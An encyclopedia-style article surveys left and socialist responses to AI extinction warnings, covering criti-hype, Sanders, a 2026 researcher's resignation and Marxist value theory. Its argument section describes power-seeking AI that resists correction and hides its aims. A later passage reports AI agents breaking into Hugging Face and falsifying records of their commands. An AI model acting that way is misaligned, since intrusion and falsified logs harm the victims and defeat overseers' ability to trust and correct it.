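# Left and socialist responses to AI existential risk

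## The extinction warning and the political left

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction, or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for years, and since 2023 the heads of several of the largest AI companies have warned of it. People on the political left disagree about how to take the warning. Some regard it as a sales pitch that makes the product sound immensely powerful and draws attention away from the damage AI already does through surveillance, job loss, military targeting errors and poor working conditions. Others think the danger is real and gives the left a further reason to constrain private power.

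The left in this dispute includes socialist and progressive magazines (*Jacobin*, *Current Affairs*, *International Viewpoint*, *The Nation*), Marxist theorists, labor unions, socialist organizations such as the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), and progressive politicians, above all Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Hardly any of them trust the AI companies. Those who want new laws have also had to fight over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

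### The argument

In the argument for extinction risk, companies build very capable AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended and resist attempts to correct them, and people permanently lose control.

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Richard Seymour, a British socialist author who rejects the extinction argument, uses "AGI" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) for a machine that outdoes people in virtually any intellectual domain, which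 is closer to what others mean by superintelligence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) identifies three properties that make a system dangerous. The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also understands the world accurately enough to work out what power over people would bring.

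Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Developers train a model rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so it can come out of training with an objective that fitted the training cases but not the intention behind them. Proponents add, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued, that a system may become very capable without becoming any better disposed toward people. Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has, and that proponents treat a manner of speaking as a real cause. But Carlsmith's definition requires only that a system plan toward objectives, not that it have an inner life, and researchers can test whether a given system plans in this way.

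On this view, almost any goal would lead a system to resist correction, because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off or rewrites its objective. A capable planner with the wrong objective therefore has reason to stay on, protect that objective, gather money and computing power, and hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. Carlsmith contrasts it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a system of this kind would work against the people containing it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, explains that proponents use the idea to argue both that misaligned systems will seek power and that alignment is difficult, since it is hard to find useful goals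 that power would not help achieve. Rejecting the idea therefore weakens both claims.

The outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers more broadly to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In one scenario, which Seymour summarizes, a system copies itself onto other machines, takes over weapons laboratories and military networks, and hires people to carry out its plans. Carlsmith argues that it would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived but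 permanently lost power over its own future.

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probabilities multiply, so someone who finds each premise 80 percent likely ends at about 26 percent. His own estimate was around 5 percent by 2070, which he raised a year later to more than 10 percent. He called the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

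Proponents think competition between companies makes all of this worse. A company that takes the time to test a model or find out why it misbehaves loses ground to one that doesn't, and each can tell itself that its rival is the careless one. In AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said that the heads of the biggest companies understand the danger and that governments must pull the brakes. The argument about competition should be familiar to socialists, because it attributes reckless conduct to market pressure rather than to the character of executives. It also gives each company an excuse, which Seymour paraphrases as the claim that if the conscientious hold back, worse people will get there first.

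### From the 2023 statement to Sanders

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning titled *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The climate writer and campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

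The statement immediately drew hostile replies. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a "media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was and drew attention away from exploitative labor, surveillance and the theft of creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought it was misleading to rank a hypothetical risk alongside climate change and pandemics, which were already affecting millions of people. The computer scientist Deborah Raji asked why something had to be "existential" to matter. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company Middle East that the people calling on "someone to act" were among the few in the world who could do so.

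The criticism was fairer to the sentence than to the Center, which published it. The sentence left out the harms that people already feel. The Center's press release called it crucial to address those harms, but the sentence spread more widely than the release.

Critics also attacked the philosophy they saw behind such warnings. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Vice's reporter described longtermism as the outlook Silicon Valley's rich use to excuse themselves from the problems of the present. The argument for preventing extinction does not depend on longtermism, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough.

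Left-wing writers called such warnings "criti-hype", a term the technology scholar Lee Vinsel had coined in 2021 for criticism that feeds on a technology's hype and adds to it. In February 2024, The Nation ran an essay in this vein, arguing that people who ascribe world-changing power to a new tool inflate its influence "to the benefit of tech entrepreneurs". The left was already divided, since *Jacobin* had just given the cover of its winter 2024 issue to an essay that took the extinction risk seriously and blamed capitalism for it. But the skeptical view prevailed. In February 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans complained in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had persuaded itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

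On December 16, 2025, in a post reproduced by the conservative site Hot Air (2025), Sanders called for a moratorium on the data centers behind the "unregulated sprint to develop & deploy AI". He wanted to give democracy time to catch up and to spread the benefits beyond the richest 1 percent. The post did not mention extinction. In a longer text, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), he included scientists' warnings of existential risk alongside deepfakes, electric bills and scarce water. In *The Nation* in April, Sanders (2026) asked what would happen if people could not regulate the things they create. On April 29 he brought American and Chinese experts to the Capitol to discuss uncontrolled AI. A contributor to the progressive site Common Dreams praised him for putting the issue inside progressive politics, "where it belongs". But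 in the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2026) criticized what they called his "descent into doomerism".

### September 2026

On Tuesday, September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who word their statements sensibly for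 the press express fear in private. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that he was most troubled by recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system automatically improves its own capabilities.

Coxon's charge was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

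Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He said Anthropic was making a real effort but had no plan so far for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and The Next Web noted that other serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero.

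Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation because he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest. He still held equity in OpenAI. His account makes a crude financial motive for hype unlikely, at least where Anthropic is concerned, but it leaves open the subtler charge that a sincere employee's fear can still serve his industry.

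The post drew more than 150 million views in two days, according to Forlini (2026), a *Fortune* reporter. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubted that Coxon's argument was any better than those of his predecessors and attributed the post's reach to its timing. A majority of Americans had turned against data centers earlier in the year, and OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He also warned that an idea can spread because it is already spreading, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for his claim. Politicians responded quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a "blind race to build a death machine first", and even Ted Cruz, a Republican who champions the AI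 race with China, said guardrails were needed. Within a week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were urging a slowdown.

This was awkward for the left because billionaires, whistleblowers and Sanders, who had just announced a bill to ban superintelligence, all appeared to be saying the same thing. The first reactions were scornful. On X, Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", and Nathan Robinson of *Current Affairs* asked whether the mechanism was supposed to be a robot with a secret lab. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (*The Intercept*, September 14), Lennard (2026) argued that whatever the executives believed, extinction talk was "a highly convenient way" of avoiding harms already known, and that it had come just as opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing. The same day, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*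 (*The Nation*), Futrelle (2026) wrote that the summer's hacking incidents were reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

*Jacobin* published both sides. Seymour's essay of September 16 was more careful than his post. He now accepted that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and argued that the hype lay in how the industry uses such beliefs. Leigh Phillips replied the next day in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that the boy who cried wolf lived in a world with wolves, and that suspicion of a speaker's motives cannot substitute for examining the evidence. He asked readers to accept only that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the skeptics allow, not that extinction was especially plausible. A week later, Branko Marcetic returned to present harms in *Jacobin*'s *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), citing the use of unready systems in war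 and health care. Some writers took neither side. *Current Affairs*' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it threatens extinction, and that "ruthless private companies" should not hold such power over the future.

These camps disagree on four questions. The most basic is what AI systems can do now and in the near future, which Seymour and Futrelle describe very differently. The second is whether talk of extinction helps the companies that sell AI or the people trying to stop them. The third is whether companies can restrain themselves in a race that none of them believes it can quit on its own. The fourth is what should replace private control if they cannot.

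## The case that extinction talk is a sales pitch

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel introduced the term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds hype, in *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay he posted online in February 2021. His targets were mostly academics, journalists and documentary makers, not engineers warning about their own products. He thought these critics believed whatever a company claimed for its technology, but called the technology terrible instead of wonderful. For example, a critic who denounces an advertising company for steering people's behavior at will confirms the company's boast that it can.

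Vinsel also objected that criti-hype wastes attention. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his 2024 follow-up, in which he criticizes progressive academics who publicly condemn technology's harms but choose to study newly fashionable technologies before many people use them or they have hurt anyone. When he discussed criti-hype on a Vice podcast, the host applied the term to predictions that artificial general intelligence would launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

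When applied to AI, the term covers a case that Vinsel's essay did not center on, because the critic is now often also the seller. This gives the critic a more direct interest in the hype, but it also makes the charge harder to prove, since a company that frightens the public may attract customers or regulators.

### From warning to sale

The argument starts from the premise that a technology dangerous enough to cause extinction must also be powerful. Michael Serazio, a communication scholar at Boston College, writes: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Readers who believe the warning accept that the technology is enormously capable without anyone having to demonstrate it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history,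 or investors would wonder what their capital was paying for.

AI's apparent power then attracts money. *Jacobin* captioned Richard Seymour's essay with the idea that a machine able to destroy everyone is also "worth sinking a massive share of society's resources into". On this reading, warnings attract investors much as promises do, because both imply that whoever owns the technology will own something unprecedented.

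Finally, governments turn to the people who issue the warning for advice about it. Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* (2025) opens with an example. In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened the eighth of his "insight forums" on AI and began by asking all the attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would destroy humanity. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, were there. Civil rights groups also attended, but the opening question had already made extinction, the companies' subject, the main one. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), a reprint of Seymour's essay, says in its summary that the industry's talk of apocalypse serves to "misdirect both opposition and regulation".

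The Marxist theorist Alberto Toscano goes further in *The Superintelligence Racket* (In These Times, November 2026). He borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's definition of a racketeer as someone who "produces a danger and, at a price, the shield ...". After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown. Toscano relays the suspicion that this was a bid for regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves and keep newcomers out. He quotes the journalist Steve Howell, who called it a plan for a cartel.

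The evidence for these steps is uneven. Company staff do advise legislators on the dangers of their own products, but advising legislators is not the same as capturing them, and the estimates at Schumer's forum ran from zero to 90 percent. The link to investment is weaker. Seymour observes that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" valuations and cites a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic. Toscano points to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market debut, which gives 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors and mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose its material risks, and a company that hides them risks being sued, so the prospectus is weak evidence that the warnings are advertising. The offering's success shows that the warnings did not scare investors away, but not that anyone paid more because of them,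 since fast-growing revenue would also explain the price.

Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI complicates this argument. The commercials sold empowerment and efficiency, and showed AI organizing book clubs and helping with children's fan letters. When the companies pay to persuade the general public, at least, they seem to prefer reassurance. A defender of the sales-pitch argument can answer that talk of doom is aimed instead at the investors and officials who decide where hundreds of billions of dollars go. That is possible, but it needs evidence from investors, and these writers offer little.

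### Why the argument does not need liars

*The extinction pitch* (Seymour 2026), a *Jacobin* essay republished under that title by the website Africa Is a Country, rejects the crude version of the charge, that executives invent a danger they do not believe in. Seymour writes that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger, because people in technology have said such things for years. He draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which records Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, telling people that climate change would not kill everyone but that AI could. Seymour notes that this kind of fear was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

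This history matters more to his argument than the share prices do. Seymour says people build something they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody because "the risk is the justification". They argue that worse people would otherwise build it first, so careful people have a duty to build it. On this reasoning, greater danger makes the duty stronger and means the careful people need more money to stay ahead, so an apparent reason to stop becomes a reason to raise more funding.

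The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a handsome report which warns that its pickup trucks may burst into flames and concludes that nothing can be done while less cautious carmakers exist. The comparison rightly makes the excuse look ridiculous. But anyone who read such a report would want the engines inspected, rather than conclude that the trucks were safe.

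Extinction talk can work as a sales pitch even if nobody is lying. People who think AI will be the most consequential invention in history are more likely than others to found AI companies. They hire colleagues who agree, and investors who share the belief are more likely to fund them. People who think the claims are overblown go into other work. After a decade of this sorting, the industry is full of people who sincerely hold a belief that is also good for business, and they sell it better than cynics would. Serazio allows for this when he writes that the warnings are part of the pitch "intentional or not".

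Defenders of the warnings often produce evidence that they are sincere, but this does not refute Seymour's version. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with long ties to effective altruism, assembles a good deal of this evidence in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 62-page record of a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with other worried people. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was already telling an interviewer that companies would have to cooperate to avoid an arms race. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Amodei made up his fears to sell shares, but Seymour could accept all of it because his own account is much the same.

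However, critics who drop the accusation of bad faith and instead explain what a belief does for an industry have to say what would count against their theory. If they treat a company's warning, an employee's resignation and a reassuring statement all as hype, the theory fits anything that happens. Seymour's treatment of the Hugging Face break-in comes close to this. He argues that OpenAI had relaxed its models' restraints and connected them to software built for hacking, so they did what they were instructed to do and "nothing went rogue". In his view, the episode exposed a company that competition had made sloppy and that can't have minded the publicity.

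Others had already gone further and called the attack a marketing stunt. The technology newsletter Platformer found this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up dealing with law enforcement. Seymour's claim is more modest, but part of his account has not held up. He wrote that the models broke in because they inferred that a server held the solutions to their tasks. According to Platformer, investigators later found that the agents had worked out how to derive the answers before the attack began, and that they falsified records of the commands they had run. Falsifying records is hard to describe as following instructions, though OpenAI may well have been careless and may even have enjoyed the coverage. Seymour's deeper objection, that a language model has no goals of its own, is about the technology and does not depend on who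 profits from the story.

### *The AI Con* and the bubble

Bender and Hanna are less forgiving than Seymour. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps the public in awe of the companies and too distracted to notice daily harms. They also consider "artificial intelligence" a marketing term. It lumps together software that makes decisions about people, classifies images, recommends films, transcribes speech and generates text, so each kind seems more impressive by association with the others. If a chatbot seems to understand what it is told, an official may more readily let quite different software decide who gets welfare benefits.

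These critics compare p(doom) with harms that have already happened. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020 after a facial recognition search wrongly matched him to footage of a theft. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a similar mistake and held her for eleven hours. Both are Black, as are most of the people such systems are known to have misidentified. The critics argue that doom already has a high probability for some people, and that officials who ask about p(doom) are not asking about them.

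The book gives more than one account of the sellers' motives. Its title suggests fraud, yet Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers "seem to believe their own marketing", and say that what matters is whether they can sell it that way. In a similar passage quoted by Religion News Service, they grant that some signers of public statements about AI risk are genuinely concerned, and accuse others of "a running of the con". They told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that AI's boosters and its doomers are flip sides of the same coin. In their view, both assume that machines of godlike power are coming.

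In another passage, quoted in the design magazine Eye, the authors ask why people who fear for humanity's future are building ever larger models that consume ever more energy, instead of working as hard as they can to decarbonize the economy. This is a fair charge against the companies, but not against everyone who gives the warning, since the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement. The authors also say that p(doom) estimates rest on fantasy rather than data. They are right that nobody has measured this probability, but the lack of data rules out confident estimates near zero as much as confident estimates near 90 percent.

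Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, has argued in lectures and essays that investors pay far more for each dollar a company earns if they expect it to keep growing. A firm that already dominates its market has little room left to grow, and its share price will collapse once investors notice. Its executives therefore need a continual supply of new stories about growth, and AI is the latest. He thinks they justify the spending by saying that AI will replace expensive workers. This does not have to be true, because a salesman only has to persuade an employer to dismiss people and buy software that does their job badly.

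In this account, a critic who repeats the industry's claims about its power helps keep its valuation up. Doctorow made this argument about social media before he made it about AI. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects Vinsel's word with Doctorow's mockery of the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg has been offering investors, meaning Meta's claimed ability to make people buy almost anything. In Salon's interview *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), Doctorow says that AI's dominance is not inevitable and that people should be working to pop the bubble.

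AI could be a bubble and still be dangerous, though. A bubble is a gap between what investors pay and what they will eventually earn. Railway shares crashed in Britain in the 1840s and internet shares crashed in 2000, but both technologies went on to change the world. Doctorow's argument gives good reason to distrust a sales forecast, but much less reason to think that the systems cannot do harm. A company desperate to justify its share price might be more reckless with them.

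### Dangerous because it is flawed

In his *Jacobin* essay, Branko Marcetic objects that the argument about extinction leaves out AI that is dangerous now, because it makes mistakes and institutions trust it anyway. Readers can easily mistake this for Seymour's case, but Marcetic does not say that superintelligence is a fantasy, and he grants that people should worry about rogue agents.

Marcetic's main example is an incident reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship sailing in the Middle East. The chatbot invented the claim that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship, and military planes had taken off before officials examined the report and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said that AI had "almost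 started a war". Marcetic adds that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear, so an ordinary chatbot error could have put humanity at risk without any superintelligence.

Marcetic also cites the American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Citing Bloomberg, he writes that military staff fed intelligence into Maven, Palantir's targeting tool, which cut target selection from hours to minutes. They assumed the tool would catch any errors, but it did not. He also says AI targeting was central to Israel's destruction of Gaza. His claim that AI is "directly responsible" for such deaths is stronger than his evidence, since in the Iranian case commanders chose speed over checking, although the software made that choice easy.

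Hype plays a part in Marcetic's account, because people who overrate a tool are slower to question its output. But the hype need not be about extinction. He says CNN reported two causes of the ship incident, neither of which has much to do with fear of superintelligence: younger analysts trusted AI too readily, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing the Pentagon to adopt it fast.

### Three claims that come apart

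Skeptics often conflate three claims about the extinction warning: that it is false, that it is self-serving, and that it is less urgent than present harms. The science writer Philip Ball's essay in *Prospect* combines the first two. Its title is *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and the line beneath it describes extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can hold any one without the others.

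A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. Someone with nothing to gain, such as a retired professor who has misjudged the technology, can also give a false warning. And a true warning can be less urgent than other problems if the danger is far off or nobody yet knows what to do about it, whereas wrongful arrests and bad targeting could stop next month. Marcetic's position requires only that the extinction warning be less urgent than these harms. Being less urgent doesn't make a warning self-serving, since plenty of disinterested people worry about remote dangers.

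The two claims that are hardest to separate are that the warnings are false and that the risk is not urgent. If the chance of extinction were zero, any real harm would matter more. But the warnings are claims about probability, and they can be wrong without the chance being zero. Suppose Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent is a hundred times too high. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is still eight million expected deaths. Someone might reasonably rank that below present harms, perhaps because such small probabilities are guesswork or because the remedies are unclear, but they would have to argue for that ranking separately.

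The charge that extinction talk is self-serving also leads to different politics depending on whether a person believes the danger is real. Those who think it imaginary will want to debunk the companies' claims and deal with the harms the companies already cause, while those who think it real will conclude that firms profiting from the fear should be the last to manage the danger.

### When a speaker's interest counts as evidence

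Defenders of the extinction warning accuse skeptics of the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Leigh Phillips's reply to Seymour includes a version of this charge. The charge is sound against anyone who argues that because AI companies profit from talk of extinction, AI cannot cause it. But people routinely give less weight to claims from those who stand to gain by them, and they are often right to do so.

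A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if it were true than if it were false. If a chief executive would warn of extinction in either case, because the warning is profitable, then hearing it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of the danger. Suppose a listener who puts the danger at 5 percent hears the same warning from a departing employee, whom they judge three times as likely to speak out if the danger is real. Their estimate should rise to about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning explains why it mattered that Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested, and why it is fair to bring up his remaining stake in OpenAI.

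A seller's interest can also count against a claim indirectly. If a seller has every reason and every means to produce proof but produces none, the listener has grounds for doubt. Exposing a source can also leave a belief without support if people hold it only because of that source. This would apply to extinction if the industry had imposed the story, but that description is inaccurate, at least as history. Seymour himself traces the idea to Nick Bostrom, and Amodei was debating it in 2013.

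People outside the AI companies also believe that AI could cause extinction. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A skeptic can reply that academics also benefit when their field seems important, and that people who think AI is unimportant seldom choose to study it. Both points are reasonable and weaken the survey. But they describe an interest that isn't specific to the industry, and people who dismiss the risk can have a stake too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he is not worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

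How much to discount a claim should also depend on how far it rests on the speaker's word. Nobody outside can check Hubinger's 10 percent figure, so a listener who distrusts his employer has reason to give it little weight. The evidence for the break-in at Hugging Face depends less on OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face reported an intrusion before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and outside investigators then examined what the agents had done.

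## Marxist accounts of AI as machinery owned by capital

Some Marxists doubt the extinction warning, whoever gives it, because they see AI as machinery owned by capital. Marx described machinery as the product of past human work, which its owners use to get more work out of living workers. If AI is machinery in this sense, the danger lies in what its owners do with it, and the idea that it could turn on humanity by itself looks confused. Marx's theory supports the first conclusion much better than the second.

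### Machinery in the *Grundrisse* and *Capital*

Marx wrote about machines at length in two places. In 1858 he drafted about twenty pages, known as the "Fragment on Machines", in notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*. Nine years later he gave the subject a long chapter in *Capital, Volume One*.

The *Fragment* is largely about fixed capital, meaning machinery and other means of production that last through many rounds of production, unlike raw materials such as cotton, which are used up in one. Marx also distinguishes living labor, the work people are doing now, from objectified labor, the past work stored in machines and materials. A power loom holds the objectified labor of the people who smelted its iron and fitted its parts, while the weaver who tends it contributes living labor.

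Marx thought that a worker's skill governs a hand tool, but that machinery reverses this relationship. The machine has the skill and strength, while the worker watches over it and prevents stoppages. Marx called the machine a virtuoso with "a soul of its own", meaning the mechanical laws at work in it. Workers do not know the science behind the machine, so they experience it as "an alien power" that belongs to their employer.

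Marx also calls machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He called the social knowledge built into them the "general intellect", writing the phrase in English. As this knowledge grows, output depends less on hours worked and more on science, and labor time becomes a poor measure of wealth. Marx expected production for exchange to break down as a result, and hoped that everyone would gain free time. Later theorists made much of "general intellect", a phrase that appears nowhere else in his work. Martin Spence argues in *Marx against Marx* that the passage is mainly about fixed capital and doesn't fit with the rest of Marx's thought, so it is a weak basis for a theory of AI.

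In the *Fragment*, Marx writes that machinery is not in itself capital and would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it were no longer money. Machines become capital when someone owns them to profit from other people's work. This distinction matters a good deal to socialists who welcome AI.

### AI as codified collective labor

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has applied these ideas to AI in the most detail. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023) he argues that AI developed by imitating the way people organize work together, more than by imitating the brain. One of his main cases is Charles Babbage's Difference Engine. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had divided the calculation of mathematical tables among dozens of people, most of whom only needed to add and subtract. Babbage designed his machine to do the adding and subtracting,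 so the division of labor came first and the machine copied it. Marx described the same sequence in the *Fragment*, where employers break workers' tasks into ever more mechanical steps until "a mechanism can step into their places".

Pasquinelli extends this account to neural networks, which extract patterns from what large numbers of people have done. *Artificial intelligence, human flourishing* (Demarty, 2025), an essay in the British communist paper *Weekly Worker*, illustrates this with photographs that people label "orange" or "not orange". Training adjusts the network until it reproduces their labels. On Pasquinelli's reading, the network has then codified the labelers' judgment, and a language model does the same with the writing of millions of people. The master in his title is the employer, whose supervision of workers is built into the machine. In an earlier article, *On the origins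 of Marx's general intellect* (2019), he traced Marx's phrase to the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s. Its supporters wanted to spread knowledge widely, whereas machinery puts the same kind of knowledge in private hands.

This is a good account of where AI's abilities come from, and it gives the public a strong claim to a share in what the companies have built. But it fits Babbage's engine, which carried out steps people had already written down, better than it fits neural networks. Nobody wrote down the steps a network uses to recognize an orange. Demarty, a programmer, calls modern AI systems "algorithms for making algorithms". A company can therefore codify the labor of millions without quite knowing what it has codified, and misalignment is a problem of this kind.

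### The value formula

In Marx's economics, the value of a commodity is the labor time that society needs to produce it. He divides it into three parts:

W = c + v + s

Here W is the value of the product. Constant capital, c, is the value of the machines and materials that production uses up. Variable capital, v, is the wage bill. Surplus value, s, is the value workers add beyond their wages.

Marx called the capital spent on machines and materials (c) "constant" because they only pass on the value they already have. In his chapter on constant and variable capital, he gives the example of cotton and a spindle, whose values reappear in the yarn. Machinery, he says, "creates no new value, but yields up its own value to the product". If a machine costs $1,000 and lasts ten years, it adds $100 a year to the value of its output, however much it produces. Workers, by contrast, can produce the equivalent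 of their wages in half a day and then work the other half for their employer.

An investor wants a return on the whole outlay, machines included, so the rate of profit is surplus value divided by constant capital plus wages, or s/(c + v). In an example from Marx's *Capital Vol. III*, a capital of 100 consists of 80 in constant capital and 20 in wages, and workers spend half the day working for the employer, which makes s equal to v. The rate of profit is then 20 percent. In the table, which starts from his figures, machines replace more and more of the workers while s stays equal to v.

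| c | v | s | W | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

As wages (v) approach zero, so does surplus value (s). Marx believed that mechanization pushes capitalism in this direction, and he called the result the tendency of the rate of profit to fall. He added that total profit can grow while the rate falls. In another of his examples, wages rise from 2 million to 3 million and constant capital from 4 million to 15 million. Surplus value goes up by half, but the rate of profit drops from 33⅓ to 16⅔ percent. Total profit can grow this way only if the workforce grows, and full automation would eliminate the workforce.

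Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, works out what the formula implies for AGI. If AGI has taken over a share α of all labor tasks L, surplus value is

s = (φ − w)(1 − α)L

where φ is the new value that a unit of labor creates and w is its wage. Automating half the tasks halves the surplus, and as α approaches 1 the surplus disappears. Capital can put this off if new kinds of work appear faster than AGI absorbs the old ones, which raises L, or if employers widen the gap between φ and w. Song also separates the tasks AGI could do from those that firms actually hand over to it, because firms wait until the machine costs no more than the wage.

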